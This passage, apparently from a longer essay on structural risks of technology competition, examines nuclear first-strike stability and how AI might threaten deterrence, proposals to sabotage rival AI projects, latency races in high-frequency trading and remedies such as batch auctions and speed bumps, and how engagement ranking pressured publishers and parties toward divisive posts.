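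The simple model leaves out a government's options besides striking or doing nothing, such as dispersing its bombers, telephoning the enemy or waiting another hour for better information. A real government also doesn't know *p*, and it doesn't know *L1* because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. A leader who expects a loss of 40 but fears one of 95 may think mostly about the 95. Ethics and public opinion matter too. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and never used this advantage to attack it, partly because American leaders thought the public would not accept it.

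Experts also disagree about whether *L1* can fall much. As Winter-Levy describes the debate, most academic theorists think that a strike which destroys 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons is nearly as foolish as one that destroys none, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. US policy, however, has long been based on the assumption that losing two cities is vastly different from losing twenty. If the academics are right, better targeting hardly moves the threshold until the targeting is almost perfect. But a rival who plans for the worst has to consider that the American government may believe the assumption behind its policy.

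### Multiple warheads and missile defense

In the 1970s both superpowers deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 50 enemy missiles and has none of its own left. With ten per missile, it can target all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. A missile with ten warheads is therefore a better weapon for a first strike, and it is also a more tempting target for one. This helps explain why fewer missiles may not mean more stability. But the arithmetic applies only to weapons whose location the attacker knows, and both superpowers kept many warheads on submarines.

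Missile defense can have a similar effect, although it sounds more benign. A system that can stop 80 warheads is almost useless against an attack with 1,000, because 920 get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the 1,000, the system can stop 80 of the remaining 100, and only 20 get through. The defense is therefore most valuable to a government that has already attacked, and an adversary can't tell from the interceptors whether their owner plans to use them that way.

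Cost was another argument against defense. In the 1960s General Glenn Kent led a study of every program that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such program by enlarging its attack, for less than the program cost. The United States then prioritized a secure second strike over limiting damage.

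In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile defense sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention it as a case in which rivals held off the destabilizing effects of a new technology, at least for a while. Both sides still competed in offensive weapons and kept adding warheads to their missiles through the 1970s.

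The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits may have been tighter than stability required. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that both superpowers could build defenses good enough to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without undermining first-strike stability. The first phase of the defenses the United States was then planning seemed to exceed that level. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and the kind of crisis the treaty's supporters feared has not followed, but American defenses still could not stop an attack by Russia's full arsenal. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles, but definitely not Russia's.

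Schelling's game gives a reason to accept such limits even without a treaty. If one side's ability to launch a surprise attack frightens the other into attacking, both may gain when that side visibly gives up the ability. A side might even benefit from improving its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their vault, and says that if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

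### Accuracy and sensing

Missiles have become much more accurate since the Cold War, and satellites and other sensors now collect far more data. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber, the skeptic of offense-defense theory, and Daryl Press argued that these advances were making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They advised the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and to avoid reducing its own arsenal. A Chinese or Russian planner who read this advice would have good reason to build more missiles and hide them better.

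Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in a 2018 letter that many technologies are improving, but that this doesn't show a dramatically new era has begun. They thought Lieber and Press needed much stronger evidence to claim that arms racing is now almost inevitable.

Two campaigns in 2025 gave some evidence of how well mobile nuclear forces would survive an attack. Israel destroyed much of Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and Ukraine damaged Russian strategic bombers on their airfields. Both attackers relied on good intelligence and unusual methods. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes from these attacks that mobile nuclear forces face a rapidly changing threat, and that China's are much more vulnerable than their number of warheads suggests. But Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. Israel could bear this because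 the warheads were conventional. A country attacking a nuclear arsenal could not accept nuclear retaliation on anything like that scale.

### Whether AI can find what is hidden

RAND held workshops with specialists in nuclear security and AI on what AI would add to the fear of a first strike. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported their conclusion that even a modest improvement in combining data about missiles might badly damage a state's sense of security.

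Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The US Navy can send its missile submarines into tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, where radar is of little use and background noise hides their faint sounds. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. His first reason is that any algorithm faces basic limits on what it can extract from noisy data, especially when the enemy adds jamming and decoys. His second is that both sides will have the new sensors, which a navy can install and maintain more easily near its own coast than near someone else's. This particularly helps Russia and China, which keep their noisier submarines in protected waters close to home.

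Attack submarines are the most serious threat to Russian and Chinese missile submarines, and the United States had about 50 of them in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. They could also endanger deterrence by accident. In a conventional war, an American captain hunting Chinese attack submarines might find a missile submarine in the same waters, and China's leaders might mistake this for the start of a disarming strike. Stefanick quotes a recommendation that the United States consider limiting its anti-submarine operations against China for this reason, even if doing so somewhat reduced its conventional advantage.

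Trucks that carry missiles are probably more exposed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said that the United States probably has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could go through this material and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the country that owns the trucks has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites used to find them. Russia and China wouldn't need AI as good as America's to do any of this.

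An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker do this, and the hardest to assess. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons might destroy command posts especially quickly. Yet some bunkers lie 700 meters underground, British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically. An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation has to get past all such safeguards and destroy the silos, trucks and submarines at about the same time. A single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

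Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes the best case on the other side. Pimpale argues that disarming an enemy is physically possible but has been too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware roughly tenfold. In the paper's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender can't keep up. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 for one side only, that side can build more interceptors than the other can build missiles. It could also afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, and underwater drones to follow any they found.

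This is possible, but much of it depends on favorable conditions. The radar satellites detect a moving submarine's wake only in certain circumstances, and the lasers need clear weather and a submarine within about 200 meters of the surface. The argument also requires a large and lasting lead. Stefanick and Pimpale disagree largely because Stefanick assumes that both sides' technology improves roughly in parallel, and Pimpale assumes that it doesn't. In a thought experiment in *AI and International Security* (2026), Jason Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The example shows how far military planning could fall behind, but AI might also speed up research on quieter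 submarines and better decoys.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, carried them out. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) likewise says that AI can improve deception, and recommends that American forces use it for that purpose. Overall, the assessments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a successful disarming strike on a major power is unlikely, unless AI advances too quickly for the target to adapt. Other governments might not notice this vulnerability, because it could come from better software for analyzing existing data rather than from something as visible as a million new sensors in the ocean.

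Countermeasures have their own dangers. Winter-Levy notes that trucks that drive faster crash more often, that submarines that avoid radio contact are harder to control, and that officers with authority to launch may launch by mistake. AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it never helps anyone find a submarine, because governments may act on the fear alone. Pimpale expects them to expand their arsenals and shorten their decision times as soon as they believe AI may threaten their deterrent, before anyone has built the new systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quicker to launch.

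### Preventive action and the commitment problem

The threshold above applies to preemption, and a government with good evidence that no attack is coming has no reason to preempt. Such evidence would not reassure a government that is considering preventive action because, like Germany's in 1914, it fears how strong its rival will be in a few years.

War harms both sides, so there should usually be some bargain that both prefer to it. Fearon explained in 1995 that they may still fail to reach one because a rising power cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell later developed the idea.

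Suppose two states will divide a prize worth 100 next year, unless they fight over it now. War costs each of them 10. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war now and a 70 percent chance of winning one next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 minus 10, or 60. If it waits, the rising state can expect the same 60 from a war next year and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state with at most 40.

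The rising state would promise to take only 35 next year, leaving its rival with 65. Both would do better than in a war today, from which the rising state could expect 20 and its rival 60. But next year the rising state will be able to get 60 and will have no reason to settle for 35. The declining state knows this and attacks, even though neither side has misunderstood anything.

Preventive war requires a large shift in power. In the example, fighting is better for the declining state than even the best outcome of waiting only if the rising state's chance of victory grows by more than 20 percentage points, which corresponds to the two sides' combined losses from war. If each side's losses would exceed the value of the whole prize, no shift is large enough. A secure second strike therefore discourages preventive war as well as preemption. By the same reasoning, a government that expects a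 rival's AI to take away its second strike has a motive to act before that happens.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to turn this motive into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking its data centers. Because every state would know this, they expect that none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

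The scheme is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side can destroy the other's weapons, but this scheme works only while each side can destroy the other's AI projects. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide and harden its data centers and to finish its projects quickly. Governments would also have to decide which training runs count as a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else.

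Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's AI development. Striking data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leaders in AI are the United States and China, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also skeptical of sabotage in their 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Pimpale adds that sabotage has to come early, because a rival with a large lead will already have trained the AI systems that matter. But the threat is least obvious early on. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes preventive war less likely but also leaves sabotage without political support.

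Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of these difficulties. They recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and allow some inspection of one another's projects. These measures would make a misunderstanding less likely. However, they do not settle whether sabotage would delay a project for years or for a few weeks, and inspections that reassure a rival may also help it choose targets.

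Governments might still not always hold back. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

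A believable promise would remove much of the motive for sabotage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using AI hardware to make such promises verifiable. For instance, a state could guarantee that its AI work will not threaten other states' nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifts. A rising power normally can't give that assurance. Both sides would need to trust the hardware, and someone would have to specify which kinds of AI work threaten a deterrent. This is difficult because the same software can sort pictures of trucks for a haulage company or an air force.

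The leading state would also have to want such an agreement. Pimpale points out that arms control has traditionally worked where it burdened both sides equally, and that a country ahead in AI would have little reason to give up its lead. In 1972 both superpowers gave up large missile defenses that the other could have overwhelmed for less than they cost to build. A treaty on AI would require the leader to give up something that might work, so it would be easier to negotiate while neither government knew which would be ahead.

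## High-frequency trading and the race for speed

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell securities faster than any person could. The direct effect of faster computers and links is to let traders react sooner to news. Some traders also use them to manipulate markets, for example by placing orders they intend to cancel to mislead others about demand, and regulators have watched for this. The structural effect arises because exchanges process messages one at a time. Whoever reacts first to a price change takes the whole gain, so every firm has to buy speed, which its rivals then match.

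Economists have used exchange records, which can time messages to the millionth of a second, to estimate what the race for speed costs. No such estimate is possible for the pressure that railway timetables put on ministers in 1914.

### One race

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell a security, and earns the spread, the difference between its two prices. When the price of something closely related moves, the market maker's quotes go stale, and a fast trader may be able to trade at the old price before the market maker cancels them. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the practice results from a flaw in the design of exchanges.

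Suppose five equally fast firms trade shares in a fund that tracks a stock index. One of them is the market maker, which offers to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99 or sell 1,000 at $10.01. Then the price of index futures jumps in Chicago, which makes each share worth $10.05, and all five firms see this at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer to sell, while the other four try to buy at $10.01 for a gain of 4 cents a share, or $40 in total. The exchange processes the five messages in order of arrival, so each firm has a one-in-five chance of being first. Each of the four buyers can therefore expect to gain $8, and the market maker can expect to lose $32.

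The market maker has to recover this money from its other customers. If ordinary investors trade 4,000 shares with it between jumps, and each share costs them a cent more than the fair price would, it collects $40. After the expected loss of $32, it has $8 left, the same amount it could have made as a sniper. It won't accept a narrower spread, because sniping would then pay better. So the investors pay for the whole $40 prize, although nobody in the race had any private information.

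Suppose there are 100 such jumps a day, and a faster link to Chicago costs $500 a day. Without the link, each firm makes $800 a day. If only one firm has the link, it wins every race and makes $4,000 a day, or $3,500 after paying for the link, while the others make nothing. All five therefore buy it. Their odds return to one in five, and each now makes $300 a day instead of $800. As in the two-player example, each firm does better by buying the link whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had bought it.

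Budish and his coauthors looked for this pattern in the prices of S&P 500 futures in Chicago and of a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of an arbitrage opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit per opportunity hardly changed. Competition normally reduces such profits, but here it only shortened the time firms had to capture them. Budish and his coauthors estimated that arbitrage between the futures and the fund was worth about $75 million a year.

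### An old rule and new machines

Exchanges kept a rule from human trading that the earlier order goes first. People on a crowded floor could apply it only roughly, but a computer applies it exactly, even when two messages arrive a few millionths of a second apart. Since the exchange must put one of them first, one firm gets the trade even if every firm has the same equipment and sees the news at the same instant.

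The pressure to buy speed therefore came from the technology and the rule together. Being a microsecond faster was of little use when traders shouted their orders, and it would be of little use with fast computers if exchanges treated orders that arrived close together as simultaneous. This makes the remedy easier to find than for most structural problems, because an exchange can change its rule without asking anyone to give up their computers.

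### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The $75 million estimate covered a single pair of securities. To measure sniping more broadly, researchers need data on the traders who arrive too late, but ordinary market data show only the trades and cancellations that succeed.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified the losers of speed races using messages between the London Stock Exchange and its traders, which include notices of failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the messages. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015 and cover every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies.

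The researchers counted a group of messages as a race if at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same stale quote, some succeeded and others failed, and they acted at the same time. The last condition was the hardest to define. A trader reacting to someone else's success must first wait for the exchange to process the order and report the result, which typically took about 150 microseconds. Even the fastest firms then needed another 29 microseconds to respond. If two messages arrived closer together than these two delays combined, the second could not be a reaction to the first, so both were probably reactions to the same earlier news. The researchers also set an upper limit of 500 microseconds on this interval.

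"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found an average of 537 races a day for each company in the FTSE 100, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, they would have come close enough together to look like a race fewer than four times a day. Most often, the winner was only 5 to 10 microseconds ahead of the first loser. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average share's trading day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume.

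Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and more than 80 percent of the losses. Under the counterfactual test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed, this suggests that if one of the six had left the market, another would have won most of its races a few microseconds later, and investors would have paid much the same.

Snipers won about 90 percent of races, a more lopsided result than in the example above, and market makers who canceled in time won the rest. Participants outside the top six had posted 58 percent of the volume traded in races. But speed gave market makers surprisingly little protection. When snipers hit a stale quote from one of the top six, that firm lost almost as much per pound traded as a slower firm did.

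### What the race costs

The average race was worth about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. The total is large only because there are so many races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping adds about 53 pence to the cost of a £10,000 trade made outside a race. They think this is too little for ordinary households saving for retirement to worry about. It matters more to large investors, because eliminating sniping would cut what they pay through the spread by about 17 percent.

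In Britain, winning these races is worth roughly £60 million a year in total. To estimate the worldwide total, the researchers applied the London rate to the volume of share trading on the world's exchanges in 2018. The results depend heavily on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race.

| Definition of a race | Share of trading volume | Saving if sniping ended | Worldwide prize, 2018 |
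|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main estimate | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| Within 3 milliseconds | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures are the least certain, because they assume that other exchanges resemble London's. They leave out futures, currencies and government bonds, where sniping may be more common because so many prices move together. They also measure how much money sniping brings in, not how much firms spend competing for it. The money snipers take from investors is a transfer, so society loses only what firms spend on the race and the value of any trades that wider spreads discourage.

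The estimate has also had little independent checking. Eric Budish helped write both the theory and the test of it. The researchers hoped that others would repeat the study elsewhere, but few people can get the necessary data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, treats races as the leading explanation for trades that occur within a few microseconds of each other, but cannot confirm it because CME's public data leave out failed attempts. In May 2026 a US appeals court wrote that investors lose more than $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage, but it was citing an estimate from the Financial Conduct Authority, which had published an earlier version of the London study.

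Defenders of high-frequency trading reply that automation has made trading much cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues agree that it has on the whole, but most of the fall in costs seems to them to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. They report that firms still measured the race in milliseconds about a decade before the study, and now measure it in microseconds or even nanoseconds. Investors may therefore have gained a great deal from the change to computers and very little from the later improvements in speed. The fall in costs is a good argument against returning to trading floors, but it doesn't show that exchanges need to process orders one at a time.

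### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive in an interval, treat them as simultaneous, and carry out the resulting trades at a single price.

In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the auction. If it didn't, the four snipers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price to about $10.05 and leave them almost no gain. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, or one ten-thousandth of the time, so it would have little reason to spend $500 a day on a link.

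A long interval keeps investors waiting, but a very short one brings back the race. Speed isn't always bad for investors. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange also lets market makers update their quotes sooner, so spreads widen only if news is frequent compared with ordinary orders.

Some European exchanges already run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), use of these auctions grew after the European Union capped "dark" trading, in which traders don't display their orders in advance. This growth is weak evidence that investors wanted protection from snipers, since many may just have wanted another place to trade once the caps applied.

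An exchange could also keep the race and sell the right to go first. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies this on blockchains, where traders who want to be first send duplicate orders that congest the network. With an auction, a trader can pay for priority directly instead of buying better equipment to get it.

### Speed bumps

In the United States, the exchange IEX has tried a different remedy. It sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. During the delay, IEX's software, which tracks prices on other exchanges, can reprice or cancel a stale quote before a sniper's order reaches it. The delay is just long enough, because news takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the New Jersey data centers where American exchanges operate. Without the software, the delay would not protect market makers,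 because their cancellations have to go through the same coil as the snipers' orders.

IEX has run its stock exchange this way since 2016. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let it do the same for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options but only about 11,000 stocks, so when one stock's price moves, a market maker may have to update thousands of quotes. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that handles about 30 percent of American stock-option volume, asked a court to overturn the decision. It argued that the SEC had no real evidence of sniping in options, and its lawyer told the judges that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants," according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

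The court rejected all of Citadel's arguments in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026). It accepted that sniping works like a tax on everyone else, because market makers without the fastest systems protect themselves with wider spreads or smaller offers. IEX had pointed out that the number of options market makers had fallen and that their spreads had almost doubled in a decade. In October 2026, the clearing house OCC announced that it would settle trades for the new exchange (OCC, 2026).

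The ruling is limited evidence of whether speed bumps work. The judges only had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, as InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026) explains. The agency had relied on letters from five market makers, its own expertise, and its earlier approval of the same technology for stocks. The market makers had an interest in the outcome, but they were also best placed to know how often snipers traded against their outdated quotes.

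IEX still has only about 3 percent of stock trading. Narrower spreads there wouldn't prove that investors as a whole were better off, because a speed bump on one exchange may move the problem to others. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay concentrates informed traders on the faster exchange. Market makers on that exchange would then need wider spreads.

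### Why exchanges resist

Exchanges earn more from selling data and speed than from trading fees, according to a summary of a talk by Budish published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto. Fast firms pay to put their computers next to the exchange's and to receive its prices early. An exchange that switched to batch auctions would make its own versions of these products less valuable while its competitors kept selling theirs. It might attract investors with narrower spreads, but if this worked, the others could copy the design, and then none could charge much for speed. A regulator could require all the exchanges to switch at once, but the firms and exchanges that profit from the present system have good reason to oppose this.

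In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, which would also affect these incentives. The rule generally bars a trading venue from carrying out a stock trade at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. Brokers therefore need to connect to all 17 stock exchanges, and the SEC estimates that the data and connections cost a broker that does so about $5.7 million a year. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that a senior official expects a decision in early 2027.

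Repeal could weaken the race a little, because a stock that trades in fewer places has fewer quotes that can go stale. But the SEC doesn't expect any exchange to close, and it thinks small ones would find it harder to grow. IEX is a small exchange, and under the present rule, traders can't ignore its prices just because its orders take longer. Repeal might therefore hurt IEX, the main American exchange that tries to stop sniping.

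### The flash crash and Knight Capital

A race for speed could also make markets less safe. Each check a firm runs before sending an order takes time, so a firm that wants to be first has a reason to run fewer. People often cite two events as evidence that this has happened.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, traced the fall to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures. It sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell faster. The futures exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began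 to recover. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

The crash shows that programs that work as intended can do damage together, and that a short pause can stop the damage. But the program that started the selling wasn't racing anyone, and there is no sign that the fast firms dropped safety checks to save time. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the CFTC that batch auctions should make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who don't fear snipers would offer to trade more at each price. That is plausible, but a tenth of a second between auctions is too short for a person to step in, so batch auctions wouldn't replace longer pauses.

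Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had updated its software to take part. A technician forgot to install the update on one of eight servers, and customer orders sent to that server set off old, unused code. The server sent out millions of orders while processing 212 from customers. The SEC later found that Knight had lacked adequate controls, including written procedures for installing new code.

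Automation made Knight's mistake far more expensive, since a person with a telephone could not have bought and sold so much in 45 minutes. Competition is less clearly a cause. Knight had to meet a deadline to join the program on the first day, but having a second technician check the servers would not have slowed its trading. Knight also bore most of the loss and had to sell itself to a rival, so it already had a strong incentive to be careful.

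## Engagement ranking and the pressure to mislead

Social networks use software to choose which posts each person sees, and anyone can now use a language model to write posts by the thousand. The direct assessment of both technologies covers their use for propaganda, such as by a government that runs fake accounts or a campaign that invents stories about its opponent. The structural assessment covers their effect on publishers, parties and sellers who would rather be honest but whose audience size depends on how strongly people react. Like trading firms that buy faster links because their rivals do, these groups may give up some honesty to keep up with competitors, even though nobody planned that outcome.

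### How a feed ranks posts

A feed has room for only a small part of what a user's friends, groups and favorite pages publish, so the platform uses engagement ranking to decide which posts to put first. Its software predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The weights determine how much a producer gains from each kind of reaction.

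*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes internal documents that revealed some of Facebook's weights. From 2018 the company measured "meaningful social interactions" with a point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

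Suppose a local newspaper publishes two posts about a school budget. A careful summary gets 300 likes and 5 long comments, for 450 points. A post accusing the school board of despising parents gets 100 likes and 40 long comments, for 1,300 points, even if most of the comments are furious and half of them attack the newspaper. The editor can see which post reached more people without knowing the formula.

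### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, because research suggested this was better for people. He expected users to spend less time on the site. The internal documents show that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and to staff fears that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In tests that August, time on the platform fell as expected, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

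Publishers could not easily leave Facebook. In interviews, the Reuters Institute found that news organizations still spent most of their social media resources there, though it often frustrated them. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13 percent at BuzzFeed and by 53 percent at Topix, a site known for local forums. That fall BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. One about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it, while news videos and articles about animals struggled to reach users. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

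Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same, according to an internal report of April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from 50 to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

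These accounts all come from people with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a political party that has become more hostile may want to blame an algorithm. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Still, a party gains little by admitting that it now posts mostly attacks, and the complaints came from countries with very different politics.

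Outside data partly support the complaints. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that the 2018 change had a large, immediate and lasting effect on the political share of users' feeds. It suggests that political posts survived the change because controversy starts conversations. It also found that pages published more political posts after a 2016 change meant to promote personal ones. Another study found that posts by local Republican groups in the United States did better after the 2018 change, but its researchers told Engadget that they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

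Facebook was under pressure too, since it sells its users' attention to advertisers. Its data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. In spring 2020 the company did this for civic and health information, where early tests had shown that it reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch it if it significantly reduced engagement.

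Facebook's parent company, Meta, later went further and demoted news and political posts in general. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organizations and found that reactions fell substantially, although the organizations didn't post less. Meta ended this policy in January 2025. A platform can thus change the incentives of every publisher at once and reverse the change just as easily.

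### How much divisiveness pays

Several audits of X, formerly Twitter, suggest that engagement ranking favors divisive posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews studies finding that X's ranked timeline favors emotionally charged and toxic posts and amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarizes a seven-week field experiment that randomly assigned active X users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Users who switched to the ranked feed engaged more and moved toward more conservative opinions, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed also favored political activists over traditional news outlets.

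Other studies suggest that hostility brings a smaller engagement reward. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that posts on X expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes got no more engagement than moderate political posts, though political posts as a whole got more than other posts. Moving the hostile and anti-democratic posts down in people's feeds lowered reported anger by about 5 points, and moving them up raised it by about as much, but the effect on emotions didn't outlast the experiment. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), which studied Facebook posts in six countries, found that negativity had no effect on sharing and reduced reactions and comments, with large differences between outlets.

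So the evidence that engagement ranking rewards political content is stronger than the evidence that it rewards angry content. The Spanish parties may still have been right about their own followers, since an average over all news posts is weak evidence about attacks on a rival party. Even if they were wrong, their belief could have led them to attack, because producers act on what they believe the ranking rewards.

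### Why tests on readers leave out producers

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. One experiment gave people a chronological feed for three months, and another showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources. Neither measurably changed how polarized people were. Many commentators took this as evidence that ranking does little political harm.

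The experiments are good evidence about readers over a few months, but they don't test the incentives of producers. Suppose a party has a million followers, and researchers give 1 percent of them a chronological feed. The other 990,000 still see its posts ranked by engagement, so the party has no reason to write differently. Both groups therefore see posts that engagement ranking has already shaped. If years of ranking have made every party nastier, comparing the two groups can't detect that change.

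A platform could test how ranking affects producers by changing the formula for everyone in some countries, then comparing what parties publish there and elsewhere over a year or more. It could also rank some publishers' posts by a different formula and see whether those publishers change their style. Facebook's 2018 change affected producers on the scale needed for such a test, but it had no comparison group.

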